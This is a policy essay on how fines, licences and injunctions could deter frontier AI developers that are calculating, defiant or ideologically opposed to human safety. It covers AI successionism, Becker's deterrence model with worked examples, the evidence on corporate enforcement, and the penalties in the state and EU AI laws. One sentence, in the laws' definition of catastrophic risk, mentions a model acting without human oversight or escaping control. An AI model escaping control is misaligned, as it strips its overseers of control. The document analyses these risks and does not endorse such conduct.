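# Deterrence and enforcement against AI developers that reject human safety goals

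## Which developers the problem concerns, and what deterrence means

Nearly every way a government can make companies build artificial intelligence safely relies on deterrence or incapacitation. Deterrence prevents conduct by making the actor expect to lose more from it than it gains. For example, a developer that would save ten million dollars by skipping a safety test will run the test anyway if it expects skipping to cost twenty million. Incapacitation removes the ability to act, so it works whatever the actor wants. A developer without chips, for instance, cannot train a large model.

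The laws that now bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, rely mostly on deterrence. They are better suited to developers that want to be safe, or at least want to avoid penalties for being unsafe, than to developers whose leaders do not care what happens to people, reject the government's authority over them, or think that protecting humanity from AI is the wrong goal.

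Five legal tools recur throughout the subject. A civil penalty is money that a rule-breaker owes the state without a criminal conviction. Damages are money that a wrongdoer owes to those it harmed, and a court normally sets the amount to match the harm. A criminal penalty is a fine or prison term that follows a conviction, which requires stronger proof. A licence is a permission that a firm must hold before it may do something, and the state can refuse or revoke it. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt.

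Civil penalties, damages and criminal fines all work by deterrence. Prison deters executives and also incapacitates those it holds. Licences and injunctions often rely on deterrence too, because they incapacitate a developer only to the extent that someone else stops its work. If a judge orders a developer to stop training a model and the staff continue, the judge can only threaten people with fines and jail, unless officers enter the building or the firm's suppliers stop serving it.

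### Three kinds of firm

Suppose a law orders developers to stop training any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and a model fails.

A calculating firm does not care about a rule's purpose and complies only when compliance is more profitable. Its managers are not hostile to the regulator. They weigh what the finished model would earn against the penalty and the chance of incurring it. If a penalty persuades them to stop training, they might have continued at half that amount and would have decided faster at double.

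A defiant firm denies the regulator's authority and resists for that reason, even when resisting hurts it. Its founders may not want to release a dangerous model, and may have halted the training run on their own. But they refuse to hand over the test results, admit the inspectors or pay the fine, because doing any of these would concede that the regulator was entitled to ask. A larger fine makes refusing more expensive, but it may also make refusing matter more to them.

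An ideologically opposed firm rejects the goal of the rule and values the forbidden outcome for its own sake. A model that fails a safety test may be what the firm set out to build. Better policing does not solve this problem, because the firm sees what the law treats as harm as a gain. A penalty can still work if the people in charge also want money, their liberty, or the chance to finish the project later. But it has to outweigh the value they place on the forbidden outcome, which does not appear in the firm's accounts.

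These labels are shorthand for what the people who control a firm do with it, since a firm has no convictions of its own. One company can contain a founder who would welcome machines as humanity's successors, investors who want a return, and engineers who would resign before they helped anyone get hurt. A fine may sway the investors even if the founder is indifferent to it, and a board vote can change which label fits the firm.

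### What earlier research on rule-breaking offers

In 1980 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz sorted corporate offenders into amoral calculators, who break rules for profit; political citizens, who break rules they think unreasonable; and incompetent organisations, which would comply if they could. They argued that an inspector should act as a policeman towards calculators, a politician who argues and bargains with political citizens, and a consultant to incompetent organisations. They warned mainly against using the wrong approach, because an inspector who treats every violation as greed will antagonise managers with honest objections, and one who tries to educate a calculator will waste his time.

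They built the typology on interviews with American inspectors and managers in fields such as workplace safety, trucking and air pollution, and did not claim that the sample was representative. Inspectors visited three large oil refineries in one California county almost every day, so the chance of getting caught was about the same at each. Officials nonetheless reported sharply different violation rates, and relations with the refineries that ranged from cooperative to resistant. Older equipment might explain some of the difference in violations, but it is unlikely to explain why some refineries were more cooperative than others.

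Kagan and Scholz's incompetent organisation matters a good deal for AI safety in general, since a careless developer can do as much damage as a hostile one, but training, audits and clear standards can help a firm that wants to comply. Their calculator and political citizen apply more directly to developers that reject human safety goals. However, none of the three types wants the harm itself. The political citizen objects to a particular rule, such as a requirement for a costly machine guard where a cheaper one would do, but does not think workers should be injured.

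The political citizen also does not usually deny that the state may regulate him, which separates him from the defiant firm. Valerie Braithwaite, a psychologist who worked with the Australian Taxation Office, drew this distinction in *Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (2009), using data from several surveys over five years. She defines resistant defiance as a quarrel with an authority's rules or how it administers them, by someone who wants the authority to behave differently. Dismissive defiance is a claim to be free of the authority altogether. The dismissive person objects less to how someone uses power than to someone else having it.

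These two forms belong to a wider set of attitudes that Braithwaite calls motivational postures. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) lists them as commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game playing. A committed taxpayer believes in the system, and a capitulating one goes along with it. A resistant taxpayer thinks the tax office is unfair and says so. Disengaged taxpayers have stopped caring what the office thinks of them, and game players treat the law as something to get around. Disengagement and game playing belong with dismissiveness, and only a dismissive developer counts as a defiant firm here. A developer that sues over a badly drafted reporting rule and obeys the judgment is resisting, which is ordinary under the rule of law.

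Confusing resistant defiance with dismissive defiance can cause problems, because people move between them. Braithwaite describes a Muslim cleric's interview on Australian television in 2005. He began by criticising dawn raids under new anti-terrorism laws while insisting that he had never broken an Australian law. Under pressure, he ended by talking of injustice as a sickness that destroys societies. She interprets this as a shift from resistance towards dismissiveness, though she acknowledges that by then he was presumably describing other people's anger. She advises responding to resistant defiance by giving people a voice in the decision. A hearing resolves less when the defiance is dismissive, because the dispute is over which freedoms the authority may limit at all. Her evidence is about individual taxpayers, and a company with shareholders and a legal department may not get angry in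 the same way, although a company controlled by one founder might.

*TASRA* (2023), by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. In one type, "willful indifference," the creators of an AI system knowingly let it cause widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit or influence. This is close to the calculating firm. Criminal use of AI, where someone intends to do damage, is a separate type. A developer that wanted AI to supplant humanity would fit neither type well, because it would intend the outcome but regard it as good.

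### The case for handing over

Some people argue that AI may or should replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, a position called AI successionism.

One argument holds that a creature matters because of its capacity for experience and for other things worth having, and that this capacity isn't tied to human biology. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. On this view, if an AI could take consciousness further and have experiences richer than any human can imagine, insisting on human control would be favouritism towards our own species, and it would be wrong to hold such minds down or fit them to human wishes. David Shapiro no longer holds this view but still accepts its material premise. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*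 (2026), he writes that humans are physical machines and that no scientific or engineering reason requires them to stay superior to the machines they build.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues more from inevitability. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to digital minds or augmented humans follows from four premises: no body speaks for humanity as a whole or can decide how the world should be run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. In a 2023 talk, he urged people to embrace succession and prepare for it instead of resisting.

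Inevitability is a weak reason to welcome anything, as the example of death shows, so the case for replacing humans with AI depends mainly on the argument from value. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), objects that value is always value to someone, and that there is no cosmic vantage point from which humans could turn out to be worth less. A successionist can answer that conscious AIs would be someone too. The objection is stronger against the further claim that people now alive should accept their own removal for the sake of minds that do not exist yet. Even if AI experience had enormous value, that would be a reason to create some of it, and a further argument would be needed to show that humans have to make way. The successors might also feel nothing, in which case replacing humanity would leave nobody to experience anything.

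### Who holds the view

Samuel's report is the fullest account of successionists as a group. In September 2025 she attended Faggella's invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. She writes that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff of think tanks that shape US government policy on AI, but she could name only the keynote speakers. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AI trained on human writing would carry on something of the human spirit. A biologist preferred that humans merge with AI, which would then direct its own evolution and ours.

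Vox describes this view as "becoming highly influential", but the evidence for that is mixed. People who attended the event did not necessarily agree with the view. Samuel was there, as was Brad Carson, a former congressman who told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that most people there disagreed with him. The couple of dozen people who went on to the drinks also disagreed among themselves. Samuel traces the view beyond the event, from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who in 2015 accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for siding with humans, to effective accelerationism. Guillaume Verdon, who founded that movement in 2022, wants advanced AI as fast as possible and has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has named its thinkers among his "patron saints". Nobody has measured how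 many people at frontier developers think this way.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a persistent critic of Silicon Valley, thinks the term "AI successionism" makes the group look too small (*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, 2026). Successionists want autonomous AIs to displace humans, the way an invasive species takes over an island. Many others in the industry reject this and want humans to become posthuman by enhancing themselves, merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres considers both camps "pro-extinctionist", because ordinary humans would be useless and in the way once posthumans ran the world. Some people hope that humans and posthumans would coexist, but Torres argues that this would not last.

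That may be a fair prediction, but it is too broad a guide to which developers would resist a safety rule. Someone who plans to upload his mind and join a superintelligence has strong reasons to want that superintelligence under control first, and Torres acknowledges that this camp wants an "aligned" AI. Torres counts Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the examples because of a passage about digital minds one day helping humanity "transcend its physical limitations", but concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out. Someone with these views could agree completely with a regulator on whether to test a model before release. So could some successionists, since anyone who wants a worthy successor has reason to fear an unworthy one. A firm is ideologically opposed when it rejects the goal of the particular rule it faces, and its beliefs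 about the far future only sometimes determine whether it does.

The best-known recent statement came from Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the frontier developer xAI. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the operating system. The post reads like an ambition, though Musk had earlier used the same image to express a worry. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes an August 2014 post in which he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for something else.

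Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collected reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball, who works for Musk's rival OpenAI, also understood him to mean a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, in which Musk was recasting an old warning while keeping his concerns about AI safety. The wording allows either reading. The critics were alarmed because a bootloader has nothing more to do once the main system is running, but in the post Musk neither said that humans should disappear nor announced any change to what xAI does.

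### From belief to conduct

The private beliefs of a person at an AI company, public statements, company policy and the company's actions are different things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the next.

Developers' private beliefs are the hardest to determine. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man building AI at one of the big laboratories who expects a benevolent AI to rule over humanity permanently. He says this is "not my preferred outcome" and that his real fear is that everyone might die, though his prediction alone could make him sound like a successionist. He is resigned, and would quite possibly vote for strict safety laws. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, found that people building frontier AI had motives including optimism for humanity, a belief that the technology is coming regardless, and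 a wish to create a worthy successor. Public remarks can be nearly as unclear. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) opens with a 2025 exchange in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated so long over whether the human race should endure that his interviewer remarked on it. Thiel said yes when asked outright whether humanity should survive.

No frontier developer is known to have adopted the rejection of human safety as its policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and Samuel herself writes that most AI companies aim to align AI with human values. Verdon runs a company, but it makes computing hardware. The signs of defiance are slightly more concrete, though they also stop short of a developer's policy. Vox reports that several of the wealthy backers of these ideas also want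 colonies or "network states" beyond the control of democratic governments. For now, AI enforcement falls mostly on firms that say they share its aims, so their cases can test whether the legal process works but can't show how it would affect a firm that wanted the opposite.

Such firms could matter even if they are rare. Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War, guessed that a fifth of people will obey any regulation, one in twenty will try to evade it, and the rest will go along as long as they see the evaders caught. These figures were his impressions, not measurements. With AI, one developer's model might also be enough to do the damage.

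Conduct is better evidence than statements of what kind of firm a regulator faces, mainly because it requires the firm to give something up. Remarks about humanity's destiny require little sacrifice, and people make them for attention or to attract recruits. Statements can also hide a firm's views. Samuel's successionists know that their view is taboo, so a developer whose leaders shared it would have good reason to publish an excellent safety policy. Explanations after the fact are no more reliable. Kagan and Scholz noted that managers who break a rule to save money may later persuade themselves that the rule was unreasonable, and their firm can then seem to have broken it on principle.

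A firm's sacrifices are harder to fake than its statements. If a developer refuses to run a safety test but runs it once the fine goes up, calculation is enough to explain the refusal. If it still refuses when the test costs nothing and the courts have upheld the regulator's power, it is probably defiant. The clearest sign of ideological opposition would be a developer losing money to bring about the forbidden outcome, for instance by removing safeguards that its customers pay for.

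These inferences can be wrong. A calculating firm may pretend to be defiant to win a softer rule. An ideologically opposed firm with patient leaders could obey every easy rule for years and break only the one that blocked its goal, so a clean record under undemanding rules is weak evidence of how it would behave under a demanding one. Some conduct also reveals a developer's intentions too late to guide a response. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the parameters that anyone can then download and run, makes its intentions much clearer but cannot get the weights back.

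## When an expected penalty changes a firm's choice

A calculating firm is the easiest kind to analyse, because it breaks a rule only when it expects to gain by doing so. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay from 1968 (reprinted as Becker 1974), the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking like any other decision about how to use time and money. He argued that people offend when they expect to do better by it than by the alternatives. His model explains why some people offend and others don't by what they stand to gain or lose, without assuming that offenders have special motives. It is still the standard model in the economics of enforcement, and with a few extra terms it also shows why penalties can fail against a defiant or ideologically opposed firm.

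### The basic condition

Suppose a developer can gain G by skipping a safety test that the law requires. If it skips the test, it has to pay a penalty F with probability p. It keeps the gain either way, so it ends up with G if it escapes and G − F if it doesn't. On average it can expect:

p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF

Running the test brings neither gain nor penalty. A firm that cares only about the average result therefore runs it when the expected penalty for skipping it, pF, exceeds the gain, G.

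Dividing both sides by p gives F > G/p, so the fine has to rise as punishment becomes less likely. If the firm has a one in two chance of paying, the fine must be more than double the gain. If the chance is one in ten, it must be more than ten times the gain. If a court only takes away the firm's profits from the offense, F equals G, and a firm that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had obeyed, while one that escapes comes out ahead.

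Becker noticed that a government can save money by lowering p and raising F. Halving p and doubling F leaves the expected penalty unchanged but requires fewer police and courts. At the extreme, a regulator could employ almost nobody and threaten an enormous fine. This stops working when the fine exceeds what the law allows or what the firm can pay.

The expected-penalty calculation also assumes that firms treat a small chance of a huge fine and a large chance of a moderate one as equivalent. A 50% chance of losing $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $50 billion both cost $500 million on average, but a cautious board would probably worry more about the second, which could bankrupt the company. A founder who likes risk might barely notice the 1% chance. Becker showed that raising the probability of punishment deters more than an equal percentage rise in its size if the offender likes risk,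 and less if the offender dislikes it. Someone who has bet a company on an unproven technology may well like risk, in which case a regulator would do better to spend money on catching violations than to ask the legislature for larger fines.

Raising a fine increases the expected penalty in proportion to the chance that a violation is caught. If a regulator catches one violation in a hundred, raising the fine by $100 million adds only $1 million to the expected penalty. Better detection also adds little if the fine is trivial.

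### A delay worth $500 million

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $50 billion. A safety test would delay its next model by several months and cost it $500 million in sales, so it would gain that much by skipping the test.

Suppose first that the law caps the penalty at $1 million. Even if the firm is certain to pay, that is only 0.2% of the $500 million it saved, so better inspectors can't make the penalty a deterrent. The penalties would exceed the savings only if a court could count more than 500 separate violations and apply the cap to each.

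Now suppose the cap is 3% of annual revenue, or $1.5 billion. The firm complies if it thinks p, the chance of paying, is above one in three. For the firm to pay, the regulator must succeed at every step of the process. If the regulator has a 70% chance of noticing the violation, then a 70% chance of proving it, then a 70% chance of winning the appeal, p is about 34%, which is barely enough. At 60% for each step, p falls to about 22%, and the firm expects to save money by skipping the test.

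| Chance of having to pay | Smallest fine that offsets a $500 million gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $500 million |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 33% | $1.5 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion |
| 1% | $50 billion |

A firm's choice depends on how likely it thinks a penalty is. A developer that wrongly believes its violation can't be detected will go ahead, and a regulator with a fearsome reputation can deter more violations than its staffing alone would.

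### When the firm wants the forbidden outcome

Becker counts "psychic" income as well as money in an offender's income, so his model can already cover a firm that acts on its beliefs. Let V be the largest sum that the people in control would give up to bring about the forbidden outcome for its own sake. V is zero for a calculating firm, while an ideologically opposed firm complies only when pF > G + V.

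In the example, a $1.5 billion fine that the firm has a 50% chance of paying has an expected cost of $750 million, which is more than enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit. If the firm's leaders would pay more than $250 million to see the untested model released, the fine no longer deters them. If they would pay more than $1 billion, the fine would not deter them even if they were certain to pay it.

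A legislature could raise the cap, but the state can never collect more than some maximum, K. No fine will deter the developer once G + V exceeds pK. A founder who would sacrifice an entire company to create humanity's successor has a V at least as large as everything the company owns, and no fine on the company can outweigh that. G + V can be large even when G is negative. A developer that loses $200 million in sales by removing its model's safeguards still comes out ahead, by its own reckoning, if it values the result at $1 billion.

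The problem is worse when a founder controls a company without owning most of it. A founder with 20% of the shares bears a fifth of any fine and receives a fifth of any gain, but he gets all the satisfaction of the outcome he wanted. If he would pay $100 million of his own money for that outcome, it counts as much in his decision as $500 million of company profit. The firm then complies only if the expected penalty exceeds $1 billion, so a $1.5 billion fine deters it only if the chance of paying exceeds two in three. The other shareholders would bear most of the fine for a choice based on his convictions, so they have a reason to stop him if they have the votes.

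A defiant firm may gain almost nothing from a violation. Handing over test results might take only an afternoon's work, so G is close to zero, but the firm's leaders also place a value, R, on refusing. The firm therefore complies when pF > G + R. A large enough fine would secure compliance if R stayed fixed, but R can rise with the fine because a heavier threat can make submission more humiliating. If each extra dollar of fine adds more than p dollars to R, raising the fine makes refusal more likely.

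All of this assumes that the firm keeps the forbidden outcome even if it is caught. If inspectors arrive in time to stop the training run, the firm gets G + V only when it escapes detection, and it complies when pF > (1 − p)(G + V). Suppose G + V is $10 billion and the chance of detection is 90%. The fine would have to exceed about $11.1 billion if the firm keeps the outcome, but only about $1.1 billion if detection stops the project. Against a firm with a large V, catching the violation early can matter more than the size of the fine.

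### A prize for finishing first and a penalty that comes late

If the first company to build a sufficiently capable system will take most of the market, a safety delay loses a developer some months of sales and also reduces its chance of being that company. Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion and skipping the test raises the firm's chance of winning it by one percentage point. That adds $10 billion to the firm's expected gain, so the $1.5 billion fine is far too small to deter it, even if the firm is certain to pay. An increase of just over a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to make skipping the test profitable despite the fine. A fine tied to revenue does not solve this, because it depends on what the company earns now, while the prize is what it hopes to earn later.

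Such a prize may not exist. Several companies might end up sharing the market, or competitors might copy the winner's methods within months. But a leader who believes in the prize will make the same calculation even if it doesn't exist, and the belief is not far-fetched among people who expect machines to surpass humans at everything.

The size of this extra gain depends on whether rivals are delayed too. If a regulator delays every leading developer by the same amount, none loses its place in the race, and the gain from skipping the test falls back towards $500 million. If it delays only one, the others benefit. The economist Jay Shimshack (2019), in *Written Testimony prepared for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, described a milder version of this effect in pollution control. He and two colleagues found that when one American state enforced the Clean Water Act more strictly,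 competitors in other states had an incentive to produce and pollute more, which offset part of the improvement. Uneven enforcement could do more damage in a race for a single prize, because it might give the lead to the developer least willing to wait.

Delay also weakens the penalty. Investigations and appeals take years, and a company that can earn a high return on its money would much rather pay later. If a developer expects a 20% annual return, a $1.5 billion fine paid in five years costs it about $600 million in today's terms. The chance of having to pay the fine must then exceed 83%, instead of 33%, to deter the developer from skipping the test. If payment is delayed by a little more than six years, even a fine that is certain to be imposed costs less than the $500 million gain. Legislators can add interest to the penalty, but ordinary interest rates would leave much of the fine's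 lost value unrecovered.

Some developers may discount the penalty for a different reason. A leader who expects superintelligence within five years may doubt that courts, money or the regulator will matter afterwards. If he thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will be able to collect, the delayed fine falls to about $300 million, which deters nothing in the example. Writing q for the chance that the state can still collect, r for the annual return, t for the years until payment, W for the prize and d for the improvement in the firm's chance of winning it, the full condition is:

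pqF / (1 + r)^t > G + dW + V

Most of these quantities are guesses about what someone thinks. A regulator can estimate lost sales from a company's accounts, but it cannot look up V or the founder's views about 2031. This makes it hard to set a fine that is just large enough, which is a reason to add a wide margin.

### Whether customers already reward safety

Customers don't want unsafe products, so markets may provide some of the incentive for safety that a regulator otherwise would. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models this mathematically. One company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency bears the cost. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge agencies more for a safer model, so it has a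 reason to pay for safety training even without a law.

The provider may still spend too little on safety. Its training benefits every agency at once, but it negotiates a fee with each one separately and keeps only part of the value it creates. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they can't do so when each bargains separately. Competition generally leads the agencies themselves to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum for safety raises total investment, although a very strict one could make the provider leave the market.

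Customers who value the test reduce G, which helps deter a calculating firm. If they would pay $300 million more for the tested model, the developer gains only $200 million by skipping the test, and the $1.5 billion fine deters it once the chance of paying exceeds about 13%. A $1 million fine would still be too small, but that would not matter if customers would pay over $500 million more for the tested model, because the firm would run the test anyway.

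The result depends on what customers are paying to avoid. Tsoy deals with ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay to avoid embarrassing itself, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against someone using the same AI to make a weapon, because most of the victims would be strangers to the agency. Tsoy's model also assumes identical businesses, a single provider, and an AI product that doesn't let one business drive the others out. The last two assumptions exclude the race for a prize, where a developer has most to gain by cutting corners. Tsoy's analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement, with proper audits and sufficiently large fines, so it can't show whether a fine would change the choice of a firm that expects to escape it.

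Customers also can influence only a developer that wants their money. An ideologically opposed firm could accept lower prices for the sake of its project, just as it accepts the risk of a fine. If a developer keeps its most dangerous model for internal use, customers never encounter that model.

### What happened in other industries

Corporate offenders have faced fines, prosecutions and inspections for decades, and the evidence that punishment deters them is weaker than Becker's model might suggest. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched 41 databases and other sources for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policies. They found 265 eligible studies and, where the data allowed, averaged the effects of similar measures. The results below come from studies that compared companies at one point in time. A positive number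 means less offending. The two kinds of statistic cannot be compared.

| Measure | Studies | Average effect on companies | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | 0.021 (difference between groups) | Marginally |
| Punishments | 10 | 0.083 (correlation) | No |
| Punishments | 5 | 0.204 (difference between groups) | No |
| Inspections and other regulatory policies | 18 | −0.061 (correlation) | No |
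| Inspections and other regulatory policies | 8 | 0.871 (difference between groups) | Yes |
| Several measures together | 6 | 0.114 (correlation) | Yes |

Punishments alone, including fines, prosecutions and jail terms, had no significant average effect on companies, individual managers or regional offending rates. Inspections appeared to deter offending strongly in one set of studies but not at all in another. Of the 25 averages that Simpson and colleagues calculated, 16 suggested deterrence, and only four of those were significant. Older studies and those with weaker designs tended to find stronger effects, so the true effects may be smaller.

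Combinations of measures did better, with small but significant effects on both companies and individuals. Two years later, the same team found a similar pattern in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), an analysis of 80 effects from 58 studies. Inspections and related policies were the only single measure that significantly affected companies, and they did so inconsistently, while combinations deterred consistently. The team concluded that a mixture of interventions would probably work best.

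This is a weaker endorsement than it sounds. In the 2014 review, "multiple treatments" meant that the original researchers had merged several things into one measure, for instance by adding together a manager's estimates of the chances of inspection and prosecution. Hardly any study in this category resembles an experiment in which a regulator added a second tool to a first and measured the effect. A correlation of 0.114 also accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in offending. The reviewers themselves later had doubts about the exercise. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used their own data to argue that averaging studies is problematic in a field that defines its subject so loosely that corporate crime can mean a price-fixing cartel, a toxic spill or a missing form.

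Research on pollution alone is more encouraging. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed mostly American studies and found that inspections and penalties consistently reduced later violations, both at the firm concerned and at other firms, and cut total emissions. An earlier review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Shimshack (2007), *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, describes a study of 77 large pulp and paper mills in which inspections cut discharges of one common pollutant by as much as 20% in the following quarter. Shimshack and Michael Ward followed 217 mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds over the next year. Nearly all of that reduction came from mills other than the one fined. The effect fell to about 27% in the second year, and warning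 notices without a fine had little effect.

Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between the two bodies of evidence. Regulators tend to inspect plants they already suspect, so comparing companies at a single point in time can make inspections look useless or even harmful. Many of the pollution studies partly avoid this problem by looking at what a plant did after an inspection or fine. They also count similar offences at similar plants.

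Even here, much larger penalties had only a modest effect. The economist Sarah Stafford studied 8,411 facilities that produced hazardous waste, after a rule change raised the possible fines to between ten and twenty times their former level. The probability of a violation fell by about 15%. This fits the model if the chance of punishment was low, since even a tenfold increase in a fine matters little to firms that expect to escape it. Managers may also calculate less than the model assumes. When Robert Kagan, the co-author of the 1980 typology of offenders, and two colleagues surveyed 233 firms, 89% could recall some penalty against another company and 63% had done something in response. Many who remembered a violation could not remember the size of the fine. The researchers concluded that penalties worked more by reminding and reassuring firms than by frightening them. A reminder helps a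 company that broadly means to comply, but it would do little to change a developer that knows the rule and rejects it on ideological grounds.

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2014), the clearest direct comparison of the two, studied 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. Where enforcement was already strong, raising either the likelihood or the size of sanctions reduced pollution, and raising the likelihood reduced it more. Where enforcement was weak, raising either could backfire. But *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Friesen and Earnhart, 2012) surveyed regulated facilities and found them equally sensitive to both, and some laboratory experiments have found that severity matters more.

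These plants were also much easier to police than an AI developer. They reported their discharges against a numerical limit, usually every month, and regulators could build a reputation across hundreds of comparable sites. On average, the plants released about a third of the pollution their permits allowed, so most were not trying to pollute as much as they could without being penalized. Presumably none of them valued dirty water for its own sake. The studies are therefore reasonable evidence that enforcement changes the behavior of firms with a V of zero, but they provide almost no information about firms with a large V.

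## The penalties in current AI laws and their use so far

The new laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois mostly require a developer to write down how it manages the worst risks and then do what it wrote. The European Union also requires developers to reduce risks, and its fines are much larger. None of these laws sets a numerical limit on danger comparable to American pollution law's limits on how much of a pollutant a plant could discharge.

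California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. New York then amended its RAISE Act to match SB 53 more closely (Gluck, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315, the newest state law, largely follows the other two (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Law | Developers covered | Violations | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
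|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; penalties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow one's own framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models with some connection to New York; academic research is exempt | Much the same, plus failing to register | Attorney general; the Department of Financial Services for registration | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
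| Illinois SB 315 (registration from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028) | Same thresholds, for models with some connection to Illinois | Much the same, plus failing to register or to hire a yearly auditor | Attorney general only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | Companies providing such models in the EU | Breaching duties on transparency and risk reduction | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

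All three state laws are about "catastrophic risk". They define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

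The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The powers it gained on 2 August 2026 include evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 101 of the AI Act also lets the Commission fine a provider solely for withholding information it has requested.

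### How the fines compare with revenue

The states' revenue threshold keeps their fines small relative to the revenue of the companies it covers. A company counts as a large frontier developer only if it earned more than $500 million in a year, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest. The largest developers earn many times the threshold. A $1 million penalty equals about ten minutes of revenue for the hypothetical developer that earns $50 billion a year.

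One act might violate all three state laws once they are fully in force. The combined maximum penalty would then be $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one, a tiny fraction of the $500 million that the hypothetical developer saved by skipping a safety test. New York and Illinois have higher penalties for repeat violations, so either state could take away that gain by proving 168 violations at the maximum penalty, about a third of the number California would need. It is unsettled whether a missing report counts as one violation or as one for each model it should have covered.

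The low caps were partly a political choice. The final version of SB 53 had lower fines and weaker enforcement powers than earlier drafts, and San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented these changes as achievements.

The EU's maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), so it rises with turnover above €500 million. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's cap. But the Commission can impose a smaller fine, and a firm that expects leniency will base its decision on that smaller amount.

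A $1 million penalty might still influence a company that depends on its reputation. A court's finding that a developer broke a safety law could worry its business customers, make recruiting harder and give plaintiffs in other cases something to cite. This harm might easily exceed the fine, but it falls mainly on developers whose customers and staff expect them to be safe. A firm ideologically opposed to human safety goals may have recruited people who would be proud of the finding.

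Breaking New York's registration rule costs even less. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A firm could therefore refuse to register for a year for $365,000 plus those fees, unless the attorney general persuaded a court to order something stronger.

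### A framework that promises little

The state laws center on the frontier AI framework, a document in which a large developer explains how it deals with catastrophic risk. California requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the developer's safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models used only internally. The developer must publish the framework, follow it, and review it every year.

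But the developer largely decides what the framework requires. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly orders any particular test. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

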